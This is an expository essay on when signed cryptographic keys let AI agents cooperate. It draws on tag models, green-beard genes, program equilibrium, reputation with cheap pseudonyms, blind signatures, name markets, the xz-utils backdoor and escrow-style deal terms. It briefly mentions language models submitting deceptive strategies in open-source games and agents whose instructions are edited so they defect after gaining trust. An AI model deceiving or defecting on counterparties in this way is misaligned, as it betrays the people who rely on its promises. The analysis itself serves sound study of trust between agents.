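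## When does an unforgeable identity support cooperation?

Suppose 100 companies form a club to exchange data. The club certifies one key for each company's agent, and the agents agree to help any sender whose message has a valid signature from a certified key. The key then serves as a tag, a marker that others use to decide whether to cooperate with its bearer. People use tags too, and *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* gives school uniforms and tribal costumes as examples. An impostor can wear a uniform but can't produce a club signature without a member's private key.

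### One meeting between members

Two members meet once, and each can help the other. Helping costs the helper *c* and gives the partner *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. Game theorists call this the donation game, and it is a form of the prisoner's dilemma. If a share *q* of the members help fellow members, the average earnings per meeting are:

- *qb* − *c* for a member who helps
- *qb* for a member who never helps
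- 0 for an outsider

With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, these come to 3, 4 and 0. An outsider who could forge the tag would also earn 4, at the members' expense, so members benefit from a tag that nobody can forge. But an unforgeable tag gives them no reason to help each other. A member who stops helping earns *c* more per meeting, which is 1 here, whatever the value of *q*. If companies copy whichever policy earns the most, the helpers will dwindle until members earn no more than outsiders.

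Helping can pay if helpers meet other helpers more often than non-helpers do. Let *u* be the share of a helper's partners who help, and *v* the share of a non-helper's partners who help. Helpers come out ahead when *ub* − *c* > *vb*, or

*u* − *v* > *c*/*b*

With these payoffs, the gap must be more than 20 percentage points. Inside the club, the gap is zero because helpers and non-helpers hold the same kind of key and meet the same partners. The club could create a gap by expelling members that don't help, but it would need records of their conduct as well as a list of keys.

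### Green beards

Biologists have studied a tag that does guarantee help. In 1964 William Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark, lets them recognise the mark in others, and makes them help anyone who has it. Richard Dawkins later pictured the mark as a green beard, and such genes are now called green-beard genes.

*Greenbeards* (Gardner and West, 2010) calculates when such a gene spreads. If a share *p* of the population carries it, a carrier meets a fellow carrier with probability *p*. It then loses *c*, and the other copy of the gene gains *b*. The average net effect per meeting is *p*(*b* − *c*), which is positive whenever *b* exceeds *c*, even if the gene is rare. Every bearded individual helps, so the gene doesn't face the club's problem.

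A problem arises if a mutant can grow the beard without helping. Such mutants, which Gardner and West call "falsebeards", are equivalent to the club's non-helping members. Gardner and West show that natural selection favours falsebeards at every frequency.

Some green beards exist in nature. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, cells with a gene called *csa* stick to one another and form a cooperative fruiting body, leaving out cells without the gene. The stickiness is both the tag and part of the help, so a cell can't easily keep one and drop the other. Gardner and West suggest that simple links of this kind explain why most known examples are in microbes, and they doubt that green beards matter much in humans.

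Another pair of slime mould genes shows what happens when a cell keeps the signal but loses the response. *tgrC1* provides a signal, and *tgrB1* governs how a cell responds to a matching signal. According to *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, mutants with an inactive *tgrB1* cheated in mixed groups. Mutants that also lacked the signal didn't cheat, so a cheat needs a matching signal. Cheats that develop only among themselves produce few spores, so natural selection probably removes them.

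Separate genes can also stay together. Gardner and West describe male side-blotched lizards that have blue throats and cooperate in guarding mates. Different genes control the colour and the cooperation, but strong selection for the combination keeps them together.

An AI agent's behaviour is usually easy to change without changing its key. Acme can become a falsebeard in a minute by editing its agent's instructions. Keys that Acme issues to copies of its agent come closer to a green beard, as long as all the copies have the same instructions.

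### Secret handshakes and simulated tags

In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson described a related idea, the "secret handshake". In a population where everyone defects, a few newcomers use a signal nobody else knows. They cooperate with anyone who returns it and defect against everyone else, so they do better than the rest and spread. In a prisoner's dilemma their success doesn't last, because someone eventually gives the signal and then defects.

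A signature on a fresh random number improves on the handshake because an eavesdropper can't learn to produce it by watching. That removes one way for defectors to get in, but an existing member can still defect.

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, ran a computer simulation in which tags did sustain cooperation. Each of 100 agents had a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. In each generation, every agent had three chances to donate, each to a random partner. It donated only if the partner's tag differed from its own by no more than its tolerance. Agents with higher scores had more offspring, which inherited their tag and tolerance, with occasional mutations.

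On average over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents donated in 73.6% of encounters when the cost of a donation was a tenth of its benefit. The rate was the same when the cost was a fifth of the benefit, as in the club example. It fell to 24.7% when the cost was half the benefit, and it stayed below 5% when agents had one or two chances to donate per generation instead of three.

The cooperation came in cycles. A group of agents with nearly the same tag helped each other and grew to make up most of the population. Then a mutant appeared with a similar tag and a lower tolerance. It received help from the group but gave little back. Its offspring became the next dominant group and helped each other because they shared a tag.

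Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, pointed out that the simulation never let an agent refuse a partner with an identical tag, because the lowest possible tolerance was zero and an agent with zero tolerance still donated to an exact match. When they repeated the simulation but let tolerance fall slightly below zero, so that an agent could refuse everyone, the donation rate dropped from 73.6% to 1.48%.

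In their reply, Riolo and colleagues argued that this version made mutation towards "never donate" too likely. With a weaker bias, or with a separate yes-or-no trait for refusing everyone, they found that cooperation could still emerge, though how much depended on many factors. They agreed that defectors can invade any particular group, but argued that cooperation survives in the population as a whole because new groups replace the ones that collapse.

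Both sides have a point, but Roberts and Sherratt's version resembles the club more closely, since a company can always refuse to help another member. Replacing a collapsing group also does little to help a company that has just sent a $50,000 dataset to a member of that group.

### Recognising the decision rule

A member can keep its key and change its behaviour because the tag and the rule for helping are separate. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) makes them the same thing, since a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that others can read and compare. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses an action.

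Suppose two players each submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, help. Otherwise, don't." Each earns *b* − *c*, or 4 with the club's payoffs. If one player switches to any other program, the two files differ, so the other player's program doesn't help and the switcher earns at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching, even though they meet only once. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea for this program back to work by McAfee in 1984.

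Two programs that never help are also in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states more generally that any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs that always take the same action. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Comparing files is also brittle, because a single extra space makes two equivalent programs count as different. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a more flexible program called εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability *ε*, it helps without checking the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and helps only if the simulated program helps.

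When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends when one program helps without running a simulation. With *ε* = 0.05, that takes 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain helps, so the one simulating it helps too, and so on back to the start.

To see why defecting doesn't pay, suppose the opponent helps with probability *x*. εGroundedFairBot then helps with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*x*, and the opponent earns

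*b*[*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*x*] − *cx*

The opponent's payoff increases with *x* if *b*(1 − *ε*) > *c*. With the club's payoffs and *ε* = 0.05, this condition holds because 4.75 > 1. An opponent earns 4 if it always helps and 0.25 if it never does.

The method gets harder with three players. Each run simulates two others with probability 1 − *ε* each, so it starts 2 − 2*ε* new runs on average. If *ε* is less than a half, this average is more than one, and the number of simulations can grow without end.

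Language models can write such programs themselves, though a player that can read its opponent's code still has to understand it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models submit code instead of actions and identified both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

Remote attestation could make the first of these programs practical. Each agent could check that the other's hardware reports the same program hash as its own, without either revealing its code. This supports cooperation only if the measured program controls the outcome. If the program leaves the decision to a language model, matching hashes don't guarantee matching choices. Acme could also switch off its machine after receiving the data. The approach suits a short, predictable program that itself holds the money or files in question.

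### What a lasting key adds

Most agents can't prove their decision rules to each other, but they can keep the same key for a long time. Suppose the club's members meet in rounds, and after each round there is another with probability *δ*. With *δ* = 0.9, a member can expect ten rounds in total. Members help the holder of any key with a clean record, and permanently exclude a key once its holder fails to help.

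1. A member that always helps earns *b* − *c* per round, or (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) in total. That is 4/0.1 = 40.
2. A member that refuses to help this round earns *b* once and nothing afterwards, a total of 5.
3. Helping is at least as good if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *b*. Multiplying out gives *b* − *c* ≥ *b* − *δb*, so *δ* ≥ *c*/*b*.

The condition is easy to meet here, since 0.9 is well above 1/5. But the calculation assumes that an excluded member can't come back.

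Suppose instead that the member can get a new key, which the others trust as much as the old one, at a cost of *F*. Refusing to help saves *c* now, but if there is another round, with probability *δ*, the member has to pay *F*. Helping is at least as good as refusing if *δF* ≥ *c*, or *F* ≥ *c*/*δ*.

The others may also fail to trace the refusal to the right key. If they succeed with probability *a*, the expected penalty is *aδF*, so the condition becomes *F* ≥ *c*/(*aδ*).

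| What happens after a refusal to help | Condition for helping | With *b* = 5, *c* = 1, *δ* = 0.9, *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exclusion | *δ* ≥ *c*/*b* | 0.9 ≥ 0.2, so it holds |
| The member must buy a new trusted key | *F* ≥ *c*/*δ* | *F* must be at least 1.11 |
| The same, but the others trace only some refusals | *F* ≥ *c*/(*aδ*) | *F* must be at least 2.22 |

The future rounds are worth only 40, so no member would pay more than that for a new key, and a higher price amounts to permanent exclusion.

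Signatures support cooperation here mainly by raising *a*, because a customer can show a signed promise to other members. The customer still has to notice that Acme broke the promise and convince others that it did.

Mistaken blame weakens the incentive to help. Suppose the others wrongly penalise a member who did help with probability *e*, perhaps because a thief used its key. Helping then reduces the chance of a penalty only from *a* to *e*, so *F* has to be at least *c*/[(*a* − *e*)*δ*]. With *e* = 0.1, the minimum *F* rises from 2.22 to 2.78. Even customers of Acme who never deal with the thief therefore benefit if Acme protects its key well.

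### When new keys are cheap

Creating a key pair takes almost no effort, so *F* depends on how others treat a key they haven't seen before. If they trust every newcomer, a defector can discard its key after each defection and return with a new one.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this problem for online communities. In its model, players meet random partners in a prisoner's dilemma with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1. After each round, a share *α* of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see every name's full record. If players can't change names, full cooperation is possible as long as *α* ≤ 1/2. This matches the condition *δ* ≥ *c*/*b*, where *δ* = 1 − *α* is the chance of another round.

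If players can change names freely, they could agree that everyone will defect forever after a single defection by anyone. In theory this also produces full cooperation, but in practice one malicious player or one mistyped key would end it.

A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect in return. A player with a good record then has little reason to cheat and start again, because it would face those defections itself. With *α* = 0.1, a large population and few mistakes, Friedman and Resnick's formula implies that established players must defect in about 58% of their rounds with newcomers. A cheat that starts again then loses about 1.11 on average, the same as the minimum *F* in the table.

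Honest newcomers face the same treatment. At *α* = 0.1, the average payoff is about 5% lower than under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do substantially better when names are free to change, the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Some distrust of strangers is therefore unavoidable when anyone can create a new identity.

People who traded cards for the game *Magic* online reportedly had a custom of this kind. When two strangers agreed on an exchange, the one without an established reputation had to send a card first. Under that custom, the recipient of Acme's message should agree to go first only if Acme has the better record.

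An entry fee for each new name would also raise *F*, but the right fee is hard to set if some players are much richer than others. In an example by Friedman and Resnick, wealthy players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. With *α* = 0.1, the fee must be at least 111 to deter a wealthy player from cheating and then paying for a new name, while a poor player can't expect to earn more than 10 from joining. A fee high enough to deter a large company from cheating could likewise keep out a small developer.

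### One name per player

Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each player a single name per community, without revealing who is behind it. An intermediary checks the player's real identity and certifies one new public key, but never learns which key it has certified. This is a blind signature, which we can illustrate with the toy RSA numbers from earlier. Suppose the intermediary's public key is *n* = 3233 with *e* = 17, and Acme's new public key hashes to 2790.

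1. Acme picks a secret number, 2, raises it to the power 17 and multiplies the result by 2790. The remainder on division by 3233 is 3017.
2. Acme sends 3017 to the intermediary, in a request signed with the key for its real identity. The intermediary checks that Acme has never had a certificate for this community, then signs 3017. The signature is 130.
3. Acme divides 130 by its secret number and gets 65, which is the intermediary's valid signature on 2790.

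The intermediary has seen only 3017 and 130, so it can't recognise the finished certificate. It could still guess which certificate is Acme's by watching which new name appears just after a request, so Acme should wait before using the certificate. Members who see the certificate know that Acme can't get another, and can trust newcomers who have one. *F* is then effectively the value of all Acme's future dealings in the community.

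The scheme works only if each player has one real identity, which is a safer assumption for people than for companies. Acme's owner could register a second company and request a certificate for it. A person could also borrow someone else's identity, though Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be reluctant to lend theirs.

### When a good name is for sale

A cheat may be able to buy a good reputation instead of building one. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, models firms whose only asset is their name. If customers can't see changes of ownership, there is always an active market for names, and no equilibrium has only good firms buying good names. Some customers will therefore trust a name because of what its previous owner did.

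A private key is particularly easy to sell this way, since the seller only needs to hand over a file and the signatures look the same afterwards. The buyer takes a risk too, because the seller may keep a copy. A key locked in a chip can still be sold by handing over the device, and a buyer who wants an identity certified as Acme can still buy the whole company.

Customers may stay loyal to a firm even if they notice that it has been sold. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) describe an equilibrium in which customers see that a firm has a new owner and correctly expect that owner to be good too. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, also finds that reputable names can keep their value after a publicly known sale. Both results describe what can happen in a model, so they don't show that a recipient should ignore a change of owner.

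A market for names can also encourage good conduct. A company that is about to close has no future rounds to lose, so reputation alone won't stop it from cheating in its last deal. If it can sell a clean key for a price *S*, cheating puts that money at risk, so it has a reason to help as long as *aS* ≥ *c*. With *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, *S* must be at least 2. This incentive depends on the price of a name rising after a success and falling after a failure, as it does in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001).

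But the same price also limits *F*. If trusted keys sell for 1.50, a cheat can replace a ruined key for that amount, which is less than the 2.22 needed to make cheating unprofitable.

### The xz-utils backdoor

So far, the gain from cheating has been the same in every round. In practice, one deal may offer a much larger gain than the others. A club member with a clean record can expect to earn 0.9 × 40 = 36 in future rounds. If the others trace half of all cheating, the expected loss from cheating is 18 even when the penalty is permanent exclusion, so a member who could gain 20 by cheating on a single deal would do better to cheat.

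XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to Lasse Collin, who had maintained the project largely alone. Several other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept more help. Tan became a co-maintainer and began publishing releases signed with Tan's own key.

In February and March 2024, Tan published two releases that contained a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, it would have let the attacker run commands through the remote login service. The backdoor checked a signature, so only someone with the attacker's private key could use it.

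Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor because logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He disclosed it on 29 March 2024, before most widely used Linux versions had adopted the affected releases.

The signatures on those releases were valid, and they came from a maintainer with authority to publish them. Replacing the Jia Tan identity would take another two years or more of useful work, a very high *F* for most purposes. The prospect of losing that work didn't deter this attacker, presumably because access to a large share of the world's servers was worth more. The chance of detection may also have looked small, since Freund found the backdoor partly by luck.

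Nobody has publicly established who Tan was, or whether the attack was planned from the start. If it was, the years of good work were part of it. A long record makes it less likely that someone is careless or greedy in small matters, but a patient attacker would build the same record. Acme's customers should therefore ask whether its past deals were as valuable as the one it is proposing now.

### Should the recipient send the dataset?

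The recipient of Acme's message can now put these risks together. Suppose it gains 10 if Acme returns the cleaned dataset and loses 40 if Acme doesn't. If *p* is the probability that Acme keeps its promise, sending the data is worthwhile when

10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) > 0

which means *p* must be above 0.8. The recipient can estimate *p* by asking four questions in order. The figures here are only illustrations, and each probability assumes that the answers to the earlier questions were yes.

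| Question | Probability of yes | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Is the key still under Acme's sole control? | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Is Acme's operator honest? | 0.97 | 0.960 |
| Is the agent running the stated model? | 0.95 | 0.912 |
| Will that model, under Acme's instructions, keep the promise? | 0.90 | 0.821 |

The product is about 0.82, so the recipient should send the data, but its expected gain is about 1, which is small compared with the 40 at risk.

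If the recipient learns that Acme stores its key in an ordinary file, it might lower the first figure to 0.96. The product falls to 0.796, just below the threshold, so the recipient should refuse. A stronger signature algorithm wouldn't fix this, because the 4% is the risk of key theft, not forgery.

Perfect protection for the key would raise the original product only from 0.821 to 0.829, while raising the last figure from 0.90 to 0.95 would increase it to 0.867. The recipient would therefore usually learn more from testing the agent's conduct than from checking the key further. The last figure is also the hardest to estimate.

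Small errors in the estimates could reverse the decision in any case. If each of the four original figures is one percentage point too high, the true product is about 0.787 and the recipient should keep its data.

The calculation also assumes that any "no" means Acme will break its promise. That is reasonable for a stolen key, since a thief is unlikely to return the dataset, but too pessimistic for a substituted model. Suppose Acme runs a cheaper model than it claims, which keeps such promises 80% of the time. This adds 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.05 × 0.80, or about 0.04, and brings the total to 0.86. With the weaker key protection, the total would be 0.83 and the recipient should send the data after all. The product of the four figures is therefore best read as a lower limit on *p*.

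### Deals that need less trust

The recipient can also change the terms of the deal so that it needs less trust. If it gains *G* when Acme keeps the promise and loses *L* when Acme doesn't, it can expect to come out ahead only if *p*, the probability that Acme keeps the promise, is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). Reducing *L* lowers that threshold.

Suppose 15 of the 40 is a cleaning fee that the recipient would normally pay in advance. Paying on delivery reduces *L* to 25. Alternatively, Acme could deposit 20 with a third party, which pays it to the recipient if the cleaned dataset doesn't arrive.

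| Terms | Gain if Acme delivers | Loss if it doesn't | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original deal | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| Fee payable on delivery | 10 | 25 | 71% |
| Deposit of 20 | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 33% |

With both protections, the recipient could send the data even if it thought Acme would probably fail. The reason for the failure also wouldn't matter much, because the deposit pays out whether a thief had the key, the operator was dishonest or the model didn't follow its instructions.

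The recipient could also send the dataset in ten equal parts and wait for each to come back before sending the next. If the value is spread evenly, the recipient can lose only 4 at any point. In the worst case Acme keeps the first part, so the recipient needs *p* to be above 4/14, or about 29%. If Acme returns nine parts and keeps the tenth, the recipient is still ahead by 5. This doesn't work if most of the value is in one part, because Acme could keep that part and return the rest.

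Deposits also give Acme a reason to keep its promise. If Acme would gain *g* by keeping the data, and the third party correctly identifies a broken promise with probability *a*, a deposit *D* leaves Acme nothing to gain on average when *aD* ≥ *g*. The formula has no *δ* because Acme would lose the deposit in this deal, whether or not there is another. A deposit can therefore support cooperation in a single meeting, even if Acme has just created its key and plans to discard it afterward.

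Someone has to decide whether Acme has delivered. A program can check that a file arrived on time, but judging whether the data is properly cleaned may take an expert. Friedman and Resnick note that bonds require a central authority, which many internet users distrust, and that escrow services add significant costs. If the third party charges the recipient 2 to hold the deposit of 20, the gain falls to 8 and the loss rises to 22, so the required probability goes back up from 67% to 73%.
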